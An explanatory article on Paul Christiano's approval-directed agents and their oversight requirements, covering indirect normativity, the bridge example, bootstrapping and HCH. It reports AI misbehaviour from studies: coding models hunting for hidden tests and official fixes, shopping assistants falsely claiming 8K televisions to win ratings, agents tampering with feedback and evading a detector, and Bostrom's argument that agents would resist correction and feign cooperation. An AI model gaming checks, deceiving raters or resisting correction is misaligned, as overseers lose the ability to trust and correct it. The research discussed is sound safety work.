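# Approval-directed agents and what early act-based proposals required overseers to understand

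## Goals, rewards and overseers: the problem the 2014 proposal addressed

An approval-directed agent is a proposed kind of artificial intelligence (AI) that takes whichever action it expects a human overseer would rate highest. Paul Christiano introduced the idea in 2014 as an alternative to machines that pursue goals. Over the following years, he and others worked out what it requires, particularly how much the overseer must know for the ratings to be worth following. The overseer's judgment of an action determines what the agent does or how its developers train it, and in many versions the overseer has AI assistants.

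Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017, led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, and founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he now advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and sits on the Foundation's board. He published his posts on his blogs, Ordinary Ideas and later AI Control. Copies remain on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and Arbital, websites where researchers and amateurs discuss AI safety.

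### Agents, demonstrations and rewards

In this field, an agent is any system that takes in information about its situation and chooses actions that affect what happens next. Examples include a chess program and a controller that continually adjusts an oil refinery's settings. The agent's policy is the rule that links situations to actions. It can be a table with one row for each situation, or it can involve a long computation. In modern systems it is usually a large neural network that assigns a probability to each possible action. Developers rarely write such a policy by hand and instead train it, either by showing it what to do or by scoring what it does.

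Training a system by showing it what to do is called imitation learning. Developers record an expert, human or machine, performing the task, noting each situation and the action the expert took. They then train the policy until it gives high probability to the same actions in the same situations. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) give the example of a car at a crossroads, where the learner receives the expert's choice, "turn right", but no information about how confident the expert was. They add that an imitator is not generally meant to outperform the expert. It may run faster and handle cases the expert never met, but its task is to reproduce the expert's way of acting. A variant called inverse reinforcement learning uses the expert's behaviour to infer what the expert was trying to achieve. A second round of training then teaches the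 policy to pursue that aim directly, sometimes with better results than the expert's.

Training an agent by scoring its actions is called reinforcement learning. The agent acts and receives a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely and the others less likely. For example, if a program answers a question in style A half the time and in style B the other half, and A earns 1 while B earns 0, one update might change the split to 60% A and 40% B. Many updates will bring it close to 100% A. The reward often arrives late, as in chess, where a program learns whether it won only at the end of the game. Most algorithms therefore also learn to estimate how much reward each position is likely to lead to, and use those estimates to adjust how likely the earlier moves are.

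Nobody tells the agent what the right move was. It has to try new moves, so it can find some that no expert would have demonstrated. The update also doesn't depend on how the agent earned the reward. If a chess program wins because its opponent's software crashed, training reinforces the moves that came before the crash just as it would reinforce a brilliant attack.

### What a slightly wrong goal could do

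A goal-directed agent chooses actions for the outcomes it expects them to produce. Training with rewards does not necessarily create such an agent, since a lookup table can learn from rewards but has no expectations. Still, many researchers in the early 2010s expected the most capable machines to be goal-directed, because people want machines that get things done. Most thinking about AI safety at the time therefore focused on how to give such a machine an acceptable goal.

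The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, made the best-known argument that this matters a great deal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defended two theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, and a machine could put all that skill into counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculating digits of pi. Becoming better at planning would give it no reason to switch to a worthier goal.

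The second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals will share many intermediate ones. An agent whose goal concerns the future has reason to survive so it can pursue that goal, to gather resources and to improve its technology. It also has reason to keep its final goal unchanged, because a later version of itself with a different goal would no longer work towards the present one.

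That last reason can turn a small mistake into a conflict. Ordinary software does nothing to stop a programmer from fixing a bug, but a capable agent with a mistake in its goal would have grounds, given that goal, to prevent the correction. Modest goals do not obviously help either. Bostrom considered an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep spending resources to check that there really are 32, and then to check the check, as long as it had no better use for its effort. He concluded that such an agent would in many situations have reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove threats to itself, and he pointed out that human beings could count both as threats and as raw material. The agent might cooperate for as long as cooperation served its goal, and then its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn", so good conduct under observation would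 be poor evidence of how it would behave later.

The argument has limits, some of which Bostrom stated himself. The orthogonality thesis concerns which agents are possible, not how hard it would be in practice to give a machine a goal that respects people. Bostrom thought that a machine devoted to the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that cares about human welfare. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a response to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) counted the belief that ethical behaviour is especially difficult to implement among the main flaws in the analysis. If Davis is right, developers can get the goal close enough to correct, and the frightening part of the argument does not apply.

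Christiano accepted that a badly specified goal is dangerous. In the 2014 post, which survives on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*, he wrote that it leads to systems that are "actively opposed to their users" and have a motive to conceal problems. But Bostrom's argument about self-preservation assumes an agent with a final goal that extends into the future, and Christiano questioned whether a useful machine needs such a goal.

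His picture of the danger also differs somewhat from the lone superintelligence in Bostrom's examples. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, he defined an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its user wants, and he accepted the comparison of a misaligned AI to a bad employee. He thought the trouble would come from numbers, as if there were ten bad employees for every human being, doing nearly all the work that matters, with nobody comparable to hire in their place. On this account, the danger does not require a single all-powerful machine. He gave it after seven more years of work on the problem, however, so it may not reflect his view when he wrote the 2014 post.

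### Describing what is good by describing how to find it out

Suppose that a machine must still have a goal. Writing down everything people value looks hopeless, since people disagree and do not fully know their own values. One way around this, which Bostrom calls "indirect normativity", is to define what is good by describing how to find it out. Similarly, a woman who does not know which charity deserves her money can leave it in her will to whichever one her sister would choose after a year of study. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 14*, one example in Bostrom's book is to have the machine extrapolate what people would want, which leaves the hard intellectual work to the AI.

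Before he proposed approval-directed agents, Christiano (2012) gave an exact definition of a goal for an AI in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. He did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but he believed it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restrictions.

Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* contains a compact version of the general idea. Let *w* stand for a possible world, meaning a complete way things could turn out. Then define

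*U*(*w*) = how good a particular person would judge *w* to be after idealised reflection.

The AI takes the action with the highest expected value of *U*. It is enough to specify whose reflection determines *U* and how that reflection proceeds, so nobody has to know what *U* is.

This only moves the difficulty. The machine still has a goal and chooses actions for the outcomes they lead to, so Bostrom's points about resources and resistance to correction still apply. Any mistake in describing the reflection becomes a mistake in the machine's goal. The reflection may also go wrong. In 2014 Christiano called the process in his own earlier scheme "truly outlandish" and worried that a person who thought for long enough might end up with different priorities or become convinced of living in a simulation.

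An overseer who evaluates outcomes must, at least in principle, be able to evaluate the entire future of the universe. Christiano thought this was "probably impractical overkill" for the machines people would be building soon. An overseer who evaluates only the next action has a smaller task, but how much smaller depends on what it takes to tell a good action from a bad one.

### Judging the result and judging the action

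A patient can judge a surgeon by waiting to see whether she recovers, or by asking the surgeon to explain the operation beforehand and deciding whether it makes sense.

A patient who judges a surgeon by waiting to see whether she recovers doesn't need to know any anatomy, and she can give full credit for a technique that no textbook can explain. But she can only judge after the operation, when it may be too late to undo the damage, and an apparent recovery can mislead her. Painkillers can hide a failed repair for months. If patients choose surgeons by success rate, a surgeon can also improve that rate by turning away the sickest patients.

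Asking beforehand lets the patient refuse the operation, and it can reveal the painkillers and the selective record if she understands what she hears. But she will also turn down a good operation she cannot understand, and she may accept a bad one from a surgeon who explains it charmingly.

Developers can train an AI system with an outcome-based reward, which they compute from the results of an action, whether or not anyone understands why it worked. Alternatively, they can have a judge rate the action itself by what the judge expects from it. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025), two leading figures in reinforcement learning, firmly favor outcome-based rewards. They call the alternative "human prejudgement" and argue that it usually caps performance, because the agent cannot discover strategies that the rater fails to appreciate. People can supply either kind of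 reward. An expert who judges a cake recipe by reading it is prejudging, while someone who eats the cake and reports that it was tasty is measuring a consequence.

Their best evidence comes from games and mathematics. AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, found new strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play. Human raters relying on what players knew at the time could not have approved those strategies in advance. AlphaProof started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs, generated a hundred million more by working with a proof-checking system, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

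Results are also hardest to fake in these settings. The rules of chess determine who won, and a proof checker accepts only valid steps. Silver and Sutton want to extend the method to health, education and science, with rewards built from signals such as heart rate, exam results or carbon dioxide levels. These signals can improve without the outcome being good. Silver and Sutton propose that users report how satisfied they are and that the reward function adapt to those reports, so that a small amount of human feedback corrects a large amount of automatic learning. They present this as a sketch of one possible approach.

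In programming, a result can look good even when the work behind it is not. Developers often train coding systems on real software projects and give the reward when the program passes its tests, which are automatic checks that it behaves as required. Passing doesn't show whether the system worked out the solution or found an existing one. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave leading models unseen problems in an environment built so that the answer could not leak. Nearly every model searched for the answer anyway. Some looked for the official fix in the project's history, inspected the version-control system's database of old files, or searched the disk for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. The attempts clustered on the hardest problems, and the models differed in how often and how far they searched. Gui attributes this behavior to earlier training in environments where the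 answer did leak. That explanation fits the way reinforcement works, but Gui studied finished models and so had to infer the cause.

Judging beforehand has its own failure, and Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, produced it on purpose. They trained small language models as shopping assistants. Each assistant could see a table of three products with their prices and features, while the buyer could not. A larger model played the buyer and also rated the assistant. The measure of real benefit was simple:

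- 0 if the buyer bought nothing
- −1 if the product failed to meet the buyer's requirement
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the buyer paid

When ratings came immediately after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while real benefit fell below zero. One assistant told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the sets on offer had 8K resolution, though neither did.

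Liang and colleagues' explanation is that a rating given on the spot depends on what the buyer currently believes about the product, and the assistant's own words have shaped that belief. Training therefore rewards the assistant for raising expectations. Their one change was to show the buyer, before the rating, a simulation of how the purchase turned out. The simulation did not depend on what the assistant had said, so the assistant gained nothing by talking the product up. Benefit and satisfaction then rose together, and the retrained assistant admitted that none of the televisions was 8K. A study with human participants also favoured the assistants trained this way.

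The experiment partly supports judging by results. But the assistant had the product table and the buyer did not, and a buyer with the table could have caught the false claim before paying. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against relying on a judge who knows less than the system than it is against judging in advance.

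## 2014: the agent takes the action its overseer would rate highest

Christiano published "Approval-directed agents" on 1 December 2014. The post describes an AI agent, Arthur, and his human overseer, Hugh. Before each step, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

Write *R*(*a*) for the rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, that Hugh would give action *a* after that long consideration. Arthur takes

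*a*\* = arg max E[*R*(*a*)]

Here E is the average of the ratings Arthur considers possible, weighted by their probabilities, and "arg max" picks the action with the highest average. If Arthur sees a 70% chance that Hugh would rate a draft letter at 1 and a 30% chance that he would rate it at 0.5, the letter's expected rating is 0.85. Arthur sends it unless some other action has a higher expected rating.

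Unlike the function *U*(*w*) from the earlier schemes, which scored whole possible worlds, *R*(*a*) scores one action. Arthur's knowledge of the distant future therefore matters only where it helps to predict what Hugh would think.

Arthur predicts the rating Hugh would give and acts on that prediction, so Hugh doesn't have to rate anything. In Oesterheld's (2019) formal model of approval-directed agents, the overseer scores each action after the agent chooses it, which is closer to how developers train real systems. Because the scoring in the 2014 post can be hypothetical, Christiano could assume favorable conditions for Hugh to do it in.

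The easiest version to picture uses a system that can assign a probability to any sentence in ordinary language. For each action, the programmer asks the system how good Hugh, the overseer, would say the action is if he "understood the current situation" and had a few hours to answer. The question therefore assumes some of the knowledge the overseer needs. Nobody has to brief the real Hugh, but Arthur, the agent, has to predict the opinion of a Hugh who is better informed than the one it has met.

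### What Hugh has to foresee

Christiano instructs Hugh to rate action *a* higher than action *b* if Hugh expects *a* to have better consequences. In simple situations, Hugh can give the best action a rating of 1 and all others 0.

So Hugh has to be able to tell in advance which of the available actions will turn out better. He doesn't have to find the actions himself, and the rule doesn't tell him to rate an action lower if he can't see why Arthur favours it. Christiano wrote that Hugh might want to know what Arthur is thinking and why. He suggested giving Hugh enough time and resources to work it out, letting several instances of Hugh keep track of Arthur's thoughts together, or approving only internal changes that people can follow. But he put these suggestions in a list of "other details", as ways to help Hugh rate actions.

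An agent that follows the rule takes the actions Hugh would rate highest, which may not be the best ones. Christiano's example is chess, where Arthur ought to make good moves, whatever Hugh thinks of them. Suppose Arthur finds a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate fifteen moves later. If Hugh studies the position for as long as the rule allows and still sees only a lost queen, he would rate the move near 0, and Arthur will play something else. Even if Hugh would see the point of a brilliant move after a day's analysis, Arthur won't play it unless it can predict that he would. In Christiano's words, the quality of decisions is limited by "the minimum of Arthur's ability and Hugh's ability".

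Silver and Sutton object to this cap when they call human ratings prejudgement. The cap would limit the agent most where the agent knows most. Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, imagines an AI that is inventing futuristic nanotechnology and considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". (IDA, or iterated distillation and amplification, is a training scheme that Christiano later built on the approval idea.) A stand-in for the human supervisor cannot rate that plan, because the supervisor does not know what the phrase means.

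### Ways round the limit

If Arthur can do no better than Hugh, why wouldn't Hugh just do the work himself? Christiano replies that automation is often worth having even at Hugh's level. Because the ratings are hypothetical, one Hugh can oversee a great many Arthurs "and spend his actual time relaxing on the beach". Christiano also describes ways to raise that level.

The hypothetical Hugh can think about each decision for much longer than would make sense if he had to make every decision himself, and he can have powerful computers and many assistants. Christiano preferred to ask what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk under normal conditions, because very long reflection might change a person's priorities. The shorter time keeps Hugh's judgment close to what it is now, but it also limits how much the overseer can improve on the present Hugh.

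Another way is to make the decisions smaller. A chess program explores a tree of possible continuations, repeatedly choosing which line to look at next. Hugh could rate those choices instead of the final move. If Arthur makes billions of them a second and the hypothetical Hugh thinks carefully about each one, the whole system can play far better than Hugh does. Hugh needs to judge whether a line deserves a closer look, but he may have no idea why the resulting move is good. Christiano wrote that an agent assembled from approved parts may make decisions "too subtle for Hugh to understand", and he called that a feature.

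The scheme works only if good small steps add up to good behaviour. Christiano expected them to if Hugh's ratings are coherent, but in the discussion under the post he called this his largest worry. Approved small steps might add up to approved overall behaviour less reliably than goal-directed parts add up to a goal-directed whole.

He also thought Arthur could help Hugh oversee a more capable successor, an idea called bootstrapping that he developed over the next two years.

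Christiano briefly lists "the benefit of hindsight" among the resources Hugh can use. This loosens the main demand of the post, because Hugh does not need to anticipate which action will have better consequences if he can see which one did. In the chess game, he would know that the queen sacrifice won. Arthur could then use its own foresight to predict how Hugh would judge the move after seeing the end of the game, and play it. Liang and colleagues' shopping assistants improved for a similar reason once their buyers had simulated hindsight.

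Hindsight also brings back the weakness of judging by results, because Hugh may see that a plan worked without seeing how. *MONA* (2025), a later paper on approval as a training signal, describes an overseer who rewards a trick "without understanding that they were doing so". If Hugh knows how things turn out, his ratings can also make Arthur reckless, as Christiano showed with an example about a bridge.

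### The bridge

Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge or take a detour. It thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes that Hugh knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. Suppose Hugh follows the simple scheme and gives 1 to the action that is in fact best and 0 to the other. Crossing is best unless the bridge collapses, so it has an expected rating of 0.99 and the detour has 0.01. Arthur therefore drives onto the bridge.

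Now suppose Hugh's ratings reflect how good each outcome is. A safe crossing earns 1, a collapse earns 0, and the detour earns 0.995 whatever happens to the bridge, because its only downside is a short delay.

| Hugh's scheme | Action | Bridge holds (99%) | Bridge collapses (1%) | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best action gets 1 | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Best action gets 1 | Detour | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
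| Rating reflects the outcome | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Rating reflects the outcome | Detour | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

Crossing scores the same under both schemes. The detour gains nearly a full point, so the agent takes it. With these odds, it does so whenever Hugh rates the detour above 0.99, that is, whenever the delay is less than a hundredth as bad as a collapse.

Christiano offered two remedies and thought that Hugh should probably use both:

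- Hugh can mark down risky behaviour. He gives a high rating for crossing only if Arthur crosses and knows that the bridge is safe. In general, the 1 goes to the action that was best before anyone knew the outcome.
- Hugh can give a very bad rating for a mistaken crossing and only a small penalty for too much caution. In general, his ratings follow the value of the possible outcomes as far as he knows them.

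The two ways of rating require Hugh to know different things. If he rates by outcomes, he needs a sense of how bad a collapse is compared with a delay, and Arthur can weigh the odds itself. If he marks down risk, he must also know what Arthur knew. Even if Hugh is certain that the bridge is sound, he has to rate crossing poorly if Arthur had a 1% doubt. Christiano noted that rating well is easier if Hugh understands what Arthur is thinking and why, and what possibilities it is considering. This is the closest he comes in the post to asking that the overseer understand the agent's internal reasoning.

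Suppose instead that Hugh has not seen Arthur's evidence and estimates the chance of a collapse at one in a thousand. He would rate crossing at 0.999 and the detour at 0.995. If Arthur predicts these ratings correctly, it will cross. Arthur has better information than Hugh, but the rule gives it no reason to use that information.

As another safeguard in high-stakes cases, Christiano wanted Hugh to sometimes give the highest rating to asking the real Hugh, even when Arthur already knows the answer. Arthur will then also ask when it wrongly believes it knows.

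### Approval inside the agent

Predicting Hugh's ratings could reintroduce goals. Arthur might run a calculation because the result will help it predict those ratings, which is choosing a means to an end. Christiano's answer was to apply the same rule to the choice of calculations, so Arthur should run one because Hugh would rate running it highly.

Hugh might rate an action highly only because he misunderstands it, such as an investment whose documents hide the fees. An agent that cares only about the rating has a reason to search for such actions, and a capable one will find them. Under internal approval-direction, the agent also chooses each step of its search by how Hugh would rate it, and he would give a low rating to looking for documents that will mislead him. Such an agent does not set out to exploit his errors, though it may do so by accident. The exploiting agent lacks what Christiano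 calls "approval for approved reasons".

The approval rule cannot govern an agent's lowest-level operations. A program moves data from one register to another because that is the next instruction, and if it first had to work out whether Hugh would approve, it would need more moves of the same kind to do so. Christiano pointed out that goal-directed programs have the same limit. A chess program does not choose each bit operation by judging whether it will help win the game. Below some level, the program just follows simple rules of thumb that its designers chose because they tend to produce approved behaviour.

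Christiano gave the example of a function he had written that used a crude rule to choose between two methods for the next step of an optimisation, with mediocre results. He could instead have labelled some cases "use method A" or "use method B" and trained a model to predict his labels. The model could also have decided when to ask him for more. He admitted that parts like this might be hard to build in general, because there is far more data on cause and effect than on what a particular person approves of.

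One reader objected that using approval to direct Arthur's internal steps only moves Hugh's errors to those steps, since he can misjudge a step in a calculation just as he can misjudge an investment. The objection seems right but incomplete. The proposal needs Hugh to be harder to fool about small internal steps than about finished actions. It also requires that no part of Arthur below those steps be searching for his mistakes. Christiano gave reasons to hope for both but did not show how to build such an agent.

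Byrnes, who is sceptical of Christiano's later training schemes, thinks people sometimes work in a similar way. In his example, Alex is proud of being honest and admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex would love Hugh's praise, but the thought of tricking him into giving it is immediately unpleasant, because Alex imagines what Hugh would think of the trick. Alex therefore judges the plan by Hugh's imagined reaction before pursuing it. This makes it more believable that a capable mind can work this way. Byrnes doesn't claim to know whether it leads to a safe AI, and leaves open what happens when the imagined overseer and the real one differ.

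### Do mistakes fail gracefully?

Christiano claimed that a slightly wrong approval-directed agent "probably won't be actively malicious". Suppose that Hugh, the overseer, is apathetic and would look only superficially at each proposed action. Arthur, the approval-directed agent, would merely do sloppy work, and Hugh would soon notice unless he had approved of hiding it. An agent with a flawed goal would instead pursue that goal with all its ability and, on Bostrom's argument, resist correction. If Arthur is cleverer than expected, some of its intelligence goes unused. Hugh can also approve changes to Arthur's reasoning, or to the choice of overseer, so an early mistake need not be permanent.

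The bridge example is a fair test of this because the mistake in Hugh's scheme was small and natural. Arthur accepts a 1% chance of disaster to save a little time, though it does not become malicious. After a hundred such bridges, the chance of at least one collapse is about 63%. Hugh can learn from sloppy work and correct it, but a collapse might kill him before he can correct this mistake.

Christiano also considered what would happen if the programmers accidentally specified the wrong overseer. A rational overseer with its own aims would approve of whatever looked reasonable to Hugh, so that he would not find and remove the bug, and Arthur would behave well until it no longer had to. Christiano thought this unlikely, since a botched description of Hugh will rarely describe another intelligent being. The exceptions he listed mostly concern the version in which Arthur learns from examples.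 In that version, Hugh types in ratings for past situations, for actions Arthur did and didn't take, and Arthur chooses the action it predicts he would rate highest if he entered a rating. Someone other than Hugh might get to the keyboard, or the simplest explanation of the ratings so far might be a program that imitates Hugh in order to influence Arthur later.

Learning from ratings that somebody actually enters also raises the question of whether Arthur would tamper with them. Christiano wrote that Arthur would not try to, and contrasted it with AIXI, a theoretical agent that picks actions to maximise the reward it expects to receive. Suppose Hugh would ordinarily rate action X 0.5 and action Y 0.6, but taking X would make him more generous and raise all his ratings by 0.2. X would then be rated 0.7, so an agent maximising its ratings would take X. Arthur instead compares the ratings Hugh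 would give both actions in the same state of mind. Hugh rates Y 0.1 higher whether or not he is feeling generous, so Arthur takes Y.

A reader asked about an argument that would alter Hugh's mind so that he approved of having been shown it. Suppose that Hugh rates doing nothing at 0.9 and showing him the argument at 0, while the altered Hugh would rate doing nothing at 0 and showing the argument at 1. Let *p* be the probability, by Arthur's own estimate, that the altered Hugh will enter the rating. The expected rating is 0.9(1 − *p*) for doing nothing and *p* for showing the argument, so Arthur shows it if *p* is above about 47%. But *p* depends on what Arthur expects itself to do. If it expects to do nothing, doing nothing scores higher, and if it expects to show the argument, showing it scores higher, so either expectation is self-fulfilling. Christiano agreed that it was hard to know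 which would win. He relied more on keeping each action too small to contain a whole attack, and on asking Hugh to rate an action as if it had not happened. In 2015, in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, he conceded that viewing highly optimised proposals might distort a person's judgment.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) tested part of this. Its agents collected apples in a simulated three-dimensional room and received feedback through pairs of blocks whose distance apart encoded a number. An agent could change its own score by pushing or throwing the blocks. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning tampered in 78% of episodes and collected almost no apples. Two agents that considered only the approval for their next action tampered in 26% and 18% of episodes. They did not go looking for the blocks, but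 if they came across some on the way to an apple, they threw them and then carried on.

The researchers then separated the action the agent took from the action it asked about, drawing the two independently from the same policy. If tampering adds a fixed amount *c* to the feedback, the agent sees

observed approval = approval of the action it asked about + *c*

The size of *c* depends on what the agent did, not on what it asked, so the bonus favours no answer and cancels out on average. These agents tampered in 12% and 6% of episodes. The 6% rate equals that of an agent that received its true rewards directly and had nothing to gain from the blocks. A separate attempt to use a trained detector to punish tampering produced an agent that tampered in 84% of episodes and had learned to evade the detector in about half of them.

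These results support Christiano's expectation that an agent with such a short horizon would not scheme for control over its ratings. The arithmetic fails if an action can raise its own score specifically, as the mind-twisting argument does. Uesato and colleagues also assumed that the overseer's approval was accurate, and used a network trained on the true rewards to provide it. The experiment therefore did not test an overseer who misjudges the action itself.

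### What Christiano left open

The copy of the post on Arbital contains three main concerns, which some other copies have lost:

- whether an approval-directed agent is generally as useful as a goal-directed one, or needs an extremely powerful overseer to be so
- whether programmers can define such an agent by examples, or need to share a vocabulary with it first
- whether anyone can realistically build an intelligent one without introducing goal-directed behaviour on the inside

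Christiano was cautiously optimistic that approval-directed agents could be useful and could be defined by examples. He thought the most important question was probably whether they would have internal goals, and guessed that the answer would depend on how AI developed. Critics later argued that the agent is goal-directed in disguise, and Christiano addressed this objection in 2015.

Developers might build AI by searching through enormous numbers of candidate programs, treating each as a black box and keeping those that behave intelligently. Christiano thought such a search could eventually find a human-level intelligence but would be a poor way to get an approval-directed one. There would be too little data about approval, and the search would favour programs that internally aim for a high score on whatever test of approval the developers used. A program that earned approval in the tests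 also need not be approval-directed elsewhere, "any more than humans are reliable reproductive-fitness-maximizers", although evolution selected them for reproduction. Christiano added that goal-directed agents face much the same difficulties, and that such a search was fortunately unlikely.

In a note written no later than 2016, he said he no longer agreed with the section's conclusions. He now thought that developers could probably make approval-directed agents with powerful black-box search or with gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, which adjusts a network's internal numbers a little at a time to improve its score. His priority had become to find a way to do this or to understand exactly what stood in the way, but he had no worked-out method yet.

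Another note connects this kind of training with learning from examples, the version of Arthur that Christiano had felt less comfortable with in 2014. In that version, a real person has to supply the examples. For at least those cases, that person needs time to think and whatever assistants or hindsight the hypothetical Hugh would have had.

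## 2014–2016: giving the overseer the agent's own help

An approval-directed agent chooses no better than its overseer can judge, so making Arthur more capable is of little use unless Hugh also becomes more capable. In the 2014 post on Arbital, Christiano suggested that Arthur might help by advising Hugh on how to define a better overseer, advising him while he rates actions, or overseeing a more powerful successor. On 21 December 2014 he published a short follow-up about this process, which he called bootstrapping.

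### A slightly smarter agent at each step

Checking a decision slowly is often easier than making it quickly. Suppose Arthur, a somewhat better programmer than Hugh, takes a minute to suggest a way to speed up a program. Hugh might never have thought of it, but in a day he can trace through the new code and work out whether it still does its job. Christiano's premise was that a weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee a slightly smarter one, which can in turn take a long time to oversee an agent slightly smarter still. He expected this to continue until the available technology, rather than the overseer, limited how intelligent the agents could be.

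How far this process can go depends on whether each overseer can judge an agent smarter than itself by the same margin. Suppose intelligence were a single number and every overseer could judge an agent 10% above itself. After twenty rounds, the latest agent would be 6.7 times as intelligent as the first overseer. If the margin halved every round, the agents would never be more than about 21% above the first overseer. Extra time does not guarantee a constant margin, since someone who cannot follow a proof in a day may not follow it in a year.

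Christiano did not need to build the agents one after another. He defined the rating of an action as what Hugh would say if, instead of taking the action, Arthur asked him "How do you rate action *a*?" While Hugh works out his answer, he can consult Arthur. Giving Hugh advice is also an action, so this second instance of Arthur gives whatever advice Hugh would rate highest, and when Hugh rates the advice he can consult Arthur again. The whole arrangement fits into two definitions:

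- Arthur takes the action with the highest expected rating.
- The rating of an action is what Hugh would say about it if he could consult Arthur.

Each definition refers to the other, so together they settle what should happen at every level before Arthur has done anything.

Nobody can carry out an infinite series of consultations, but Arthur can learn to predict the ratings from examples. The system asks Hugh to rate a random sample of the actions Arthur proposes, and developers use his ratings to train a model of his judgment. If each action has a 1% chance of being sampled and Arthur proposes a million, Hugh rates about 10,000. Arthur gives Hugh little help at first, but as it learns, the two together become a more capable overseer, so later ratings reflect better judgment than early ones.

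Christiano's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes this kind of supervision for systems that, for example, trade assets or operate heavy machinery. The system consults a person very rarely and otherwise does what it thinks the person would have told it to do. People usually imagine instead that such a system runs on its own, follows a person's instructions, or acts while a person watches and can override it.

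Christiano thought counterfactual oversight might avoid some problems with training on a fixed set of examples. For instance, if every photograph of a wolf in the set also contains snow, the system may learn to recognise snow instead of wolves. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, he argued that such coincidences are unlikely to make a human-level learner behave badly in predictable ways if it keeps learning while Hugh is consulted at random. If the learner can foresee the mistake, it can also foresee that Hugh would give it a low rating.

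Random consultation improves Arthur's later choices but does little to block a bad action now. With a 1% chance of review, a disastrous proposal has a 99% chance of going ahead. Byrnes also sees a problem in the number of judgments needed. A person considers several plans a second on an ordinary day, so a useful workforce of AI systems would probably need billions or trillions of evaluations. A learned model of the human would have to make nearly all of them, and Byrnes asks what happens when its judgments differ from the human's. He regards Christiano's algorithms for bootstrapping as a dead end.

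### Ten questions each

Suppose Hugh can ask helpers ten questions before he answers, and each helper can do the same. His ten questions can lead to 100 more, then 1,000, then 10,000 at the fourth level. If the helpers at that level answer unaided, 11,111 people have worked on the problem, including Hugh. At 15 minutes each, they have done nearly 2,800 hours of thinking.

Ought was a research organisation that studied how to split up difficult thinking in this way. Its paper *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* illustrates the method with the question "What is 351 × 5019?" A worker who finds this too hard can ask three helpers for 300 × 5019, 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019, then add 1,505,700, 250,950 and 5,019 to get 1,761,669. Each helper can also split up their own multiplication. In Ought's version, the worker decides how much of a fixed budget of questions each helper may use.

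Removing the budget gives HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano defined it in *Humans Consulting HCH*, dated 29 January 2016. Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested a name that contains itself.

Christiano called HCH his best way at the time to precisely specify "a human's enlightened judgment", though he said it had plenty of problems. HCH also eases his 2014 worry about very long reflection, because the total amount of thought can grow enormously while each copy of Hugh thinks for only an hour.

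When the post reappeared on LessWrong in 2018, readers asked how the chain of questions would end. If the real Hugh passes his question on unchanged, so does every copy, and nobody answers it. Another reader described a policy that does finish, in which Hugh answers whatever he can and splits anything harder into simpler parts. For example, if he cannot prove a theorem but sees that it would follow from three smaller results, he asks for a proof of each. The copies do the same until they reach results they can prove, then pass the proofs back up. The method is wasteful, because copies in different branches may prove the same result thousands of times.

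Without such a policy, more than one machine may fit the definition. Suppose Hugh always repeats what the machine tells him. Then a machine that answers "yes" to everything imitates him perfectly, and so does one that answers "no". One reader worried about a worse case, in which an answer brainwashes whoever receives it into giving the same answer. Christiano agreed that HCH has many solutions if the chain of questions never ends, and said that somebody would need to rule out bad ones.

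The same reader asked what a limited version could achieve if everyone had a day to think and could ask ten questions, with ten levels in all. That is about 1.1 billion days of thought, or three million years. Christiano guessed that this much thought was in the right range for getting from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, and admitted that most people were less optimistic. The reader replied that a day is not enough to become fluent even in calculus. Three million years is plenty if the problem splits into pieces that a beginner can handle in a day, but neither showed that it can be split that way.

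Christiano's guess assumed that the people could use pointers, which are labels for pieces of information that a person can either open and read or pass to a helper unread. Ought notes that without pointers, the workers could not sort a list of a million items, because no one could read the whole list to pass it on.

A stronger variant, called strong HCH, also lets Hugh keep a pointer to a helper, send follow-up messages, return to an earlier point in the conversation or refer one helper to another. Ought points out that pointers, combined with helpers who can ask their own helpers, are enough to carry out any computation, since each person could perform one step of a simple computer. Hugh and his copies still have to work out which steps to ask for.

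Developers can only approximate HCH by replacing its perfect copies with a trained system. Christiano proposed a version in which a prediction program guesses what a person would say after consulting the same program. In what he called max-HCH, which is closer to approval-direction, a reinforcement learner chooses the answer that a person would score highest after consulting the same learner.

An earlier wording of the post, *Humans consulting HCH* on Arbital, explains why the person in max-HCH consults the learner instead of HCH itself. Christiano thought a learner that maximised scores from HCH would be much more likely to act well. But developers can't get scores from HCH to train such a learner. They can get scores from a real person assisted by the current learner.

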